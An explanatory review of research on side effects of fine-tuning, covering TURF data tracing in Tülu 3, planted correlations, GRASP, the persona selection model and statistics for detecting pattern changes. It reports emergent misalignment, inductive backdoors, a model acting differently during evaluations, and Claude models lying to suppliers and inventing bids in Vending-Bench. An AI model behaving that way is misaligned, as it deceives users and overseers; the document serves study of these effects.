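### Tracing failures to Tülu 3's training data

SURF finds a failure but not its cause. To look for causes, Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 has released all the data it used to train the model, including about 940,000 SFT examples. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches this data for a prompt feature that tends to occur with the unwanted behaviour.

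TURF first uses a language model to write ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every example answer. A program then groups the prompt attributes by meaning into 25,000 clusters. When Tülu 3 fails on a prompt, TURF takes these steps:

1. One judge describes the bad answer without seeing the rubric. (A judge that has seen it tends to write something useless like "didn't follow instructions".) A second judge, which does see the rubric, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
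2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that are closest in meaning.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among the prompts that belong to those answers.
4. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with code if the question uses elaborate vocabulary. TURF gave "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

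Such a count is only a lead. It takes no account of how common an attribute is in the whole dataset, so an attribute that most prompts share could get a high count for almost any behaviour. But several of the cases are convincing when one looks at the data itself:

| Prompt | Tülu 3's habit | Likely source in the SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary | Writes code | One coding dataset with many formal prompts |
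| Question about who made an AI model | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity |
| Question about the iPhone 13 | Refuses | Several refusals to give technical details of that phone |
| Maths problem in two numbered parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | The phrase follows 93% of such problems, in over 100,000 examples |
| Short, simple request | Writes a story, about 8% of the time for the prompts shown | Plain questions with fiction as the example answer |

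The iPhone case needed only a keyword search. The last case is simply bad data, since the model learned exactly what the examples showed. The identity examples are all correct, but the dataset has too few examples about other companies' models to show where the habit should stop.

One of the maths datasets used to train Tülu 3 makes up 6.8% of its SFT data. LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, appears in 23% of this dataset's prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to such tools, so it can only invent their output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX commands to problems from another maths dataset without changing the content, Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The habit persisted even after reinforcement learning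 on maths problems, which rewards correct answers.

The other case involves data extraction, for which Tülu 3's training examples have headings such as "Context:" and ask for answers like "YES" or "No". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into this layout but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word instead of working the problem out, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B kept about the same length and accuracy, so the layout itself does not make the questions harder. Both explanations seem right here. Tülu 3 has learned a format that interferes with its reasoning, which fits the format view, and it uses that format when the prompt resembles a particular part of its training data.

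### Changing the data and retraining

A match between a habit and a dataset could be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues also changed the data and trained new models. Tülu 3's data includes coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers deny the premise. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims of the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

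The new models were trained on different numbers of these denials and of correctly answered questions about true inventions. Removing denials and adding correct answers each made the models deny fewer true inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so they kept the behaviour the data was meant to teach. Leaving out the rest of coconot also made the models deny true inventions less often, which suggests that the habit comes partly from the 250 examples and partly from a more general tendency to contradict.

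They did the same with the closing phrase "I hope it is correct". Models whose training data never contained the phrase never wrote it, so Tülu 3's use of it did not come from pretraining. With mixed data, the pattern rate rose with the number of two-part problems that had the phrase and fell with the number that lacked it. Training on next-token probabilities should have this effect, because the model learns roughly how often the phrase follows such a problem.

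These retraining experiments cover only two habits and stop after SFT, whereas Tülu 3 also went through preference training and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues measured three other habits in its released checkpoints and found that the later stages strengthened some and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict, but did not remove them. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all had such habits, though the smallest had them most consistently.

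Outsiders cannot check any of this for Haiku. TURF has to search the SFT examples, and the decisive test requires removing some of them and retraining the model, but developers of closed models don't let outsiders do either. Several members of Murray's team work at Anthropic, but the paper does not trace Haiku's strange arithmetic to Anthropic's data, so the idea that an accidental correlation causes it is a guess by analogy with Tülu 3. *idSCD* (2026) explores a less direct method, which uses the correlations between keywords and labels in a trained classifier to identify the datasets it was trained on. Even if this worked on chat models, it would only show whether a known dataset was used in training, not which of its examples caused a behaviour.

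### Planted correlations

Instead of searching for causes, researchers can put a correlation into the data themselves. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For instance, facts about which country a place belongs to might all have the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They fine-tuned OLMo 2 chat models on 21,606 such examples and measured how often the models completed a fact correctly. In one test, they presented facts in a pattern that belonged to a different kind of fact.

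| Model | Pattern from training | Paraphrase | Another kind of fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

A model could fail on a borrowed pattern simply because it has never seen the fact in those words, and the paraphrase column tests for this. Unfamiliar wording seems to explain most of the smallest model's drop, since an ordinary paraphrase lowered its score nearly as much. For the largest model, a paraphrase lowered the score by 10 points and the borrowed pattern lowered it by 54, so the pattern itself must have caused errors. The result is real, but it is clearest in the 13B model.

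One could object that the pattern was relevant, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral. A sentence never states whether it is about a country or a continent, so the pattern is a reasonable clue to its meaning. The effect of a pattern alone is also limited. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?". But the models trained on the planted patterns completed no more than 28% of such nonsense sentences correctly.

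Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted two kinds of flaw in training data. In feature ambiguity, the correct answers share an irrelevant feature, such as a date. In distributional narrowness, the correct answers cover only a small part of the range they should, as when every maths answer lies between 1 and 5. They put each flaw into either 10% or 90% of the data and trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy on normal test questions after SFT.

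| Task and planted flaw | 10% of the data | 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 0.551 | 0.567 |
| Maths: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 0.538 | 0.643 |
| Questions on a text: answers contain a certain word | 0.466 | 0.469 |
| Questions on a text: answers contain a date | 0.399 | 0.423 |
| Questions on a text: answers come from its last 70% | 0.439 | 0.320 |
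| Questions on a text: the answer is always "no answer" | 0.465 | 0.108 |
| Writing under constraints: answers use a tiny vocabulary | 0.385 | 0.329 |

(On two other writing tasks the models scored zero at both levels.)

Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy, which limits what their results show about this view. Most of the planted flaws did not lower accuracy, and the narrow range of maths answers was even associated with higher accuracy, which seems to count against the view. But if a model had begun to put needless dates into correct answers, the side effect one would expect, its score would not have changed. Their design also suits preference training better than SFT, because the dates separate good answers from bad ones and SFT trains only on the good ones.

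The one collapse in accuracy, on the "no answer" dataset, can be explained without any correlation with the prompt. A model that has learned to give the same answer to most questions will get most of them wrong, much like the model that answered "True" to everything. Accuracy on this dataset fell less with preference training, but Shuieh and colleagues ran that training with a lower learning rate and for one pass through the data instead of three, which may explain the difference.

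### Class balance and answer length

Datasets also differ in ways that nobody intends or notices, such as how many examples have each label. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA, each on one dataset, and tested every copy on all the tasks. The datasets included product and film reviews, toxic comments, arithmetic and code.

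Krishna and colleagues trained models on two versions of a set of product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart. About 81% of the original reviews are positive, and for the second version they raised the share of negative reviews to 50%. The model trained on the original version classified 77.15% of film reviews correctly. The model trained on the balanced version classified only 57.80% correctly, where chance is 50%, because it labelled too many of them negative. Krishna and colleagues suspect a correlation with length. Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones, so the model may have learned to label long reviews negative, and film reviews show no such difference in length. This would be an accidental correlation, but they did not test the explanation, for example by evening out the lengths.

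The paper reports that balancing raised accuracy on toxic comments from 39.10% to 50.05%. However, another table in the paper gives the first figure as 49.10%, which would mean balancing had almost no effect.

Models also seem to carry over the length of the example answers to other tasks. After training on one generation task, they often answered another at a length between what they wrote before and that of the training examples. This might explain why training on code raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 9.78% to 19.18%, while training on Goat, a set of arithmetic exercises with very short answers, raised it only to 13.42%. The code answers are closer in length to worked maths solutions. But code also has to proceed in ordered steps, and Krishna and colleagues did not separate the effect of those steps from that of length, so the improvement may have come from the steps,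 with length only a by-product.

They also trained on product reviews with deliberately wrong labels and found that this transferred to other tasks no worse than training on correct labels. But both models scored just under 49% on film reviews, which means they were guessing. The comparison therefore tells us little about what either model learned, and it isn't strong support for the view that models learn hidden features rather than content.

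### Removing the correlated part of the gradient

If a side effect comes from an accidental correlation, it should be possible to block it during training while the model still learns the target task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, GRASP, which does not require knowing the side effect in advance.

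They start from the way the data came about. Suppose that a developer collects financial advice from a forum where most posters lean to the right politically. The examples then carry the task, giving financial advice, together with an unintended trait, a political slant. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the gradient of each example $i$, for a given weight matrix, is the sum of two parts:

$$g_i = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top + g_i^T$$

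The first part trains the model to show the trait, using a matrix $u_S v_S^\top$ that is the same for every example and varies only in strength, $\alpha_i$. The second part, $g_i^T$, trains the model on the task, and its direction varies because advice on mortgages and advice on pensions require different changes. Over the whole dataset, the trait's contributions therefore add up, while the task's are spread over many directions. A further assumption is that the trait produces larger gradients than the task, because the original model gave a low probability to the two appearing together. This agrees with the gradient formula in the first section, in which improbable tokens have the largest gradients.

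Under these assumptions, the trait can be read off from the total change in the weights, $\Delta W$. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple directions, ordered by size, with a procedure called singular value decomposition. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ describe the largest of them, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

$$1 - |u_1^\top u_S| \cdot |v_1^\top v_S| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\bar{\alpha}_S}\left(\frac{2\lVert \mu_T \rVert_F}{\sqrt{r_T}} + O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{N}}\right)\right)$$

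The left side is the error, which is 0 when the largest direction is exactly the trait's direction. Its upper limit shrinks as the trait's average strength $\bar{\alpha}_S$ grows. The first term in the brackets grows with the size of the average task gradient $\mu_T$ and shrinks as the task spreads over more directions ($r_T$). The second term comes from the random variation $\tau$ between examples and shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows.

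GRASP then trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and its only use is to find the largest direction $u v^\top$ for each weight matrix. The second run starts again from the original model and removes that direction from every gradient $g$ before each step:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top$$

Earlier methods delete a trait from the model's internal activations, which can do harm if the model needs that trait for legitimate purposes. GRASP leaves any existing trait in place and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it.

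Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested it on three datasets. Two, insecure code and bad medical advice, cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. The third was the right-leaning financial advice from Reddit.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers elsewhere, incoherent ones excluded (%) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
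| | Target task: insecure completions (%) | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers elsewhere, incoherent ones excluded (%) | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| | Target task: adherence to the intended style (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Financial advice | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| | Target task: substance of the advice (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

In the first two experiments, the side effect mostly or wholly disappeared and performance on the target task barely suffered, so the two must be largely separable in the weights. The political result is less impressive than it looks, because before any fine-tuning the model had a probability of 0.336 for a right-leaning answer and scored 1.69 for the substance of its advice. GRASP thus removed just over half of the political drift, and the model trained with it gave better advice than the ordinary fine-tuned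 model but much worse advice than the original. Fine-tuning on Reddit posts had made the model worse at giving advice, which was the task it was supposed to learn.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets for which their assumptions were plausible, and the theorem gives no guarantee where the task itself dominates the update. Finding the largest direction also doesn't show what it represents. Any feature that all the examples share would accumulate in the same way, including a harmless format that the developer wants to keep, so someone still has to judge whether to remove it.

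The results are also less specific to this view than the word "spurious" in the paper's title suggests. In Tülu 3, a feature of the prompt determines whether a habit appears. In the insecure code data, every example has the unwanted trait, so no feature of the prompt could indicate when to show it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the trait's spread to other topics by a change in the persona that the model is likely to adopt, whatever the prompt. Their account is close to the third explanation.

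## The view that models infer a general character from narrow data

Models trained on the insecure code data from the last section give harmful answers on unrelated topics, although nothing in the prompts acts as a trigger. The third explanation of side effects is that the model infers the author's character from the example answers. Someone who leaves security holes in other people's programs without mentioning them is probably dishonest in other ways too. A model that has learned to write like this person would then answer other questions the way this person might.

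### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit others with the idea. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, which requires some grasp of what those people want. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to predict how someone in his position would act. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters, including fictional characters and AI systems, personas. On this view, a chat assistant's answer is the model's prediction of what one persona, the Assistant, would write next in a dialogue with a user, and fine-tuning refines the model's picture of the Assistant.

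According to the persona selection model, pretraining leaves the model with a probability for each persona that the Assistant might have, and every training example changes these probabilities. Personas that would be likely to give the example answer gain probability, and the others lose it. One can write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h) \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

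Here $h$ is a persona, $P(h)$ is its probability before fine-tuning, and $D$ is the training data, with prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. Suppose the original model gives a careful Assistant a probability of 99.9% and a malicious one 0.1%, and that the careful one would leave a security hole in 5% of its programs and the malicious one in 50%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by ten, so after three examples the two are about equally likely. Real training doesn't follow the rule this closely, because with thousands of examples the rule would make the malicious persona almost certain, whereas the fine-tuned models described below still give harmless answers most of the time.

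An Assistant persona that sabotages code but is otherwise decent would fit the data just as well, so the view must include a reason why training produces the broader persona. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, where they trained models on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only on medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They found that the broadly harmful version fitted the training data better for the same size of change in the weights.

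On the persona view, fine-tuning should change the content of answers on many topics, and the changes should fit together as the traits of one person do. On the format view, the facts and opinions in a model's answers should stay the same, and on the accidental correlation view they should change only where a trigger is present. The persona view also predicts that training on the same answer will have different side effects depending on what the answer suggests about its author. Insecure code suggests sabotage if nobody asked for it, but only a willingness to help if the user requested it. Marks and colleagues note that inoculation prompting with such a request removes the broad effect.

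A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential could train it to deny having one, or to reply that it can't disclose the contents. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. If this view is correct, training on that answer will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

The view is hard to refute because it is flexible. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant has a single consistent persona, that the model always stays in character, or that personas explain everything a model does. They also discuss Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to deny correct sums, which Murray and colleagues attribute to an accidental correlation. In one case the model confirmed in its hidden reasoning that 3+5=8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then apologized. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable Assistant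 who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. Such an Assistant should say "no" however the question is phrased, but Haiku's answers depended on the wording, as one would expect from an accidental correlation.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose example answers contained security holes without warning the user about them. Then they asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An LLM judge rated about 20% of the answers as misaligned, including some that recommended enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

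Several control models help to narrow down the cause:

- One model trained on similar coding requests with secure code as the answers. It gave practically no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code does not cause the effect by itself.
- Another trained on the same insecure code, but its prompts explained that the user needed it for a class on computer security. This model also stayed aligned.
- A "jailbroken" model trained on answers that comply with harmful requests. It gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure code model, for its part, refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken one, so it had not simply lost its training to refuse.

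The security class control is the most informative because the example answers were identical and only the apparent motive for writing them differed. A strict format view cannot explain the difference in results, but the accidental correlation view might. A model could learn to associate the insecure code with the mention of a class, and then behave normally on prompts that don't mention one.

Some evidence from models' internal activations supports the persona view more directly. Wang and others (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder on misaligned versions of GPT-4o and found a feature they named "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the model's behaviour more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The feature is also active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened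 a representation the model already had. Chen and others (2025) likewise found directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and both prompts and training data can shift a model along them.

Marks and colleagues caution that the features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later. If so, current tools will mostly find features from pretraining, which fit the researchers' view.

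### Old bird names, film robots and lists of numbers

Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful, so a model trained on them could learn to produce harm without inferring a character. Old bird names are a better test because they are harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 200 obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in that century. Marks and colleagues report that it claimed, for example, that the United States had 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. Models trained on current bird names did not do this.

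The training data contained nothing about American states, so the model must have drawn on its knowledge of the period from pretraining. No format or trigger word explains that. However, the result can be explained without a character, since a model that had only learned to continue an old document would give the same answers as one that had adopted the character of a speaker from the 1880s.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a model to respond like the Terminator of the second film, a robot that protects people. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, the model behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film. The training examples showed only the protective robot, so the model must have connected it to the murderous one through what it already knew about the films.

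Marks and colleagues also point to models that acquire a behaviour from descriptions of it. Berglund and others (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and others (2025) trained a version of Llama Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations, and it began to do so. Both models were trained on documents, which is not SFT in the usual sense, but they do show that a model can adopt a habit it has learned as a fact about its character, without example answers to imitate.

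The persona view explains subliminal learning poorly. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Nothing in the lists would suggest a love of owls to a reader, and the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. If the student had inferred the trait from the numbers, a shared base model should not have been necessary. The more likely cause is that models from the same base have nearly the same weights, so training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects.

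### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat it. The *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

The finding appears in a passage on Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs. The model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500, and has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email and set prices. Its score is the final bank balance, which the card gives for two settings of how much the model reasons before it acts.

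| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct that earlier models had shown in the test. Anthropic says that the new model also fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals, so leaving out the training apparently removed some of the business sense along with the dishonesty. The lower balance may also be partly due to the model forgetting more. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens at maximum effort as at high effort, so the test's software had to condense the model's record of earlier events more than twice as often.

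It is tempting to read this as the persona view at work in a real product. A hard-nosed trader who assumes that everyone else is cheating may well be a liar too. But the card supports much less than that:

- It speaks of "training" and of "training environments" in this passage, and does not call the training SFT. An environment is usually a simulated task for reinforcement learning.
- It reports Anthropic's conclusion without the experiment behind it. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, so a comparison of the two models cannot isolate the business training.
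- The passage does not say whether the dishonesty also appeared outside business tasks. If lying to suppliers had paid off in training, then lying to suppliers in Vending-Bench would be the learned behaviour itself and no side effect at all.

Similar conduct returned in later models. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs attributes such behaviour to training environments that reward it, and adds that the models seem to avoid regarding themselves as bad and so find excuses for what they do. That would fit a persona that still regards itself as decent, but the rewards alone could explain the behaviour.

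### The explanation from similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and can be explained without an evil persona. In their account, the more a new prompt resembles the training prompts, the more the model behaves as it did in training, and one can measure this resemblance before training begins.

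They fine-tuned six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. For the test they took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 to which a small model with an evil system prompt could give a clearly harmful answer. Then they ran each original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations in a middle layer to get a centre, $\mu_{\text{train}}$. The distance of a test prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$ from the training data is

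$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

An LLM judge scored how evil each of the fine-tuned models' answers was, from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking), compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

This agrees with the gradient formula from the first section, in which an example influences another input more when the model processes the two similarly. The figure probably overstates how well single answers can be predicted, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the best correlation. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60). Another complication is that open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful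 answer, tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets. Li and colleagues found no strong link between open-endedness and closeness for insecure code.

The researchers also rewrote datasets in another format with the same content. In a dataset of unpopular tastes, a user asks what music the model likes, and the model says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Advice in chat form caused more misalignment than the equivalent code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. The distance account predicts this result because the evaluation questions are also in chat form. The persona view could also explain it, because a sentence inside a program is weaker evidence about the programmer than the same sentence in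 conversation.

The persona view is harder to reconcile with evidence that the direction in activation space separating misaligned answers from aligned ones can depend on the training data. Soligo and colleagues had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different harmful datasets, as one would expect if all of them had adopted a similar persona. Li and colleagues confirmed this for advice and chat datasets, with cosine similarities of around 0.8. But in Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

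These numbers are strong evidence against a single evil persona that any harmful dataset can bring out. However, the persona selection model does not require one. Training on bad medical advice could make one character, such as a quack, more probable without affecting another, such as a saboteur.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting the original model to be evil, either through the system prompt or by showing it eight evil answers. They reason that if fine-tuning worked by switching the persona, all three methods should produce the same pattern. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness across all 2,000 prompts, with insecure code as the training data.

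| Model | After fine-tuning | Evil system prompt | Eight evil answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

The patterns differ overall, but the paper's claim that prompted personas show no trend is too strong. With the evil system prompt, Olmo has about the same correlation as after fine-tuning, and Gemma has a strong one in the opposite direction. Neither is visible in that column's average of −0.08. The comparison is also a demanding test of the persona view, because the system prompt is an instruction to be evil in every context, whereas fine-tuning might make an evil persona more probable mainly in contexts like the training data. Marks and colleagues explicitly allow the context to affect which persona appears.

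Both accounts have difficulty explaining the effect of meaningless changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions. The evilness scores for variants of the same question had an average spread of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. A random token carries almost no information about who is answering, so a stable character should not be so sensitive to it. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes either, with correlations of about −0.1. Li and colleagues did better by fitting a new direction to the fine-tuned model's scores, which reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But fitting this direction requires the fine-tuned model's answers, so it cannot be used to make predictions before training.

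Distance helps predict where the new behaviour will appear, and does so better than any version of the persona view so far, but the persona view is still the better guide to what that behaviour will be. Distance does not explain why a model trained on insecure code would express a wish to rule the world, or why one trained on bird names would give the wrong number of US states.

### How stable the effects are

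Li doesn't report a range for the ablation figures over repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much they would change if someone retrained the models. Other studies suggest that small changes in the data or the measurement can greatly affect results.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misaligned models produced by narrow fine-tuning, but describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work implies. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. This quick recovery turned out to be mostly a response to a difference in answer length between the datasets, which makes it weaker evidence that the model's original character was easy to restore. Once the lengths were evened out and the meaning kept, models could be made misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

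The measured rate also depends on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies reuse Betley's approach, and that its results depend on its small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. The approach can also count answers as malicious when the model has only lost ability. They tested 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for 8 kinds of misaligned behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates often differed widely in which kinds they showed.

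## How a change in output patterns is detected

The misalignment rates in the last section depended heavily on the questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer. A surface pattern, such as a repeated phrase, is easier to measure because a program can count it without a judge. But a higher count after fine-tuning could be due to chance, and counting only helps if someone knows which phrase to look for.

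### Comparing two pattern rates

The basic test runs the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, with the same sampling settings, and counts the answers that contain the pattern. To find side effects, the test uses prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning task. If a stock phrase appears in 40 of 2,000 answers before fine-tuning and 110 of 2,000 after, its rate has risen from 2% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 175%.

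Two sets of 2,000 answers from the same unchanged model would also differ a little, because sampling is random. The usual check divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of such chance differences:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers, and $\hat p$ is the rate across all the answers, 3.75%. This gives a $z$ of about 5.8. If the model had not changed, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, the conventional threshold. It would be as extreme as 5.8 less than once in a hundred million comparisons.

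The model has almost certainly changed, but the size of the change is much less certain. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that includes Wilson's method, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 2.7% for the first rate and 4.6% to 6.6% for the second. The relative rise could be from about 90% to 290%.

Some prompts invite a certain phrase from almost any model, so it helps to compare the two models prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for all comparisons of models on the same questions. Suppose that 30 of the prompts in the example produced the phrase both before and after fine-tuning. Another 10 produced it only before and 80 only after. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which the models agree, and gives

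$$z = \frac{80-10}{\sqrt{80+10}} \approx 7.4$$

Collecting several answers to each prompt can cause the opposite problem. If the 2,000 answers are ten answers to each of 200 prompts, they are not independent observations, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error would reduce the $z$ of 5.8 to 1.9, which is no longer significant. One can avoid this problem by averaging the answers to each prompt, then computing the standard error across prompts.

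Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, because this changes the model's behaviour. A test at temperature zero (greedy decoding) could entirely miss a phrase like the one in the first section. If the pattern is the first word of an answer, one can read its probability directly from the model without sampling.

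The comparison also has to be between the right two models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, note that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the name that programs use to access it. Tests run under that name before and after that date therefore measured two different models. They also warn that frequency alone doesn't make a phrase a bad habit, since technical terms need repeating and reassurance can suit a personal question. If fine-tuning makes answers longer, each answer has more room for any given phrase, so the rate per thousand words is also worth computing.

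### Rare patterns and long lists of words

A relative rise of 175% can be easy or very hard to detect, depending on where it starts. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. If the test should detect a real change 80% of the time (a power of 80%), $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The table applies the formula to the same relative rise from three starting points.

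| Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5% | about 460 |
| 0.2% | 0.55% | about 4,800 |
| 0.02% | 0.055% | about 48,000 |

In 48,000 answers, the rarest phrase would appear only about 10 times before fine-tuning and 26 times after. A developer who reads a few hundred outputs will almost certainly miss the change, even though a service with millions of users will produce the phrase every day.

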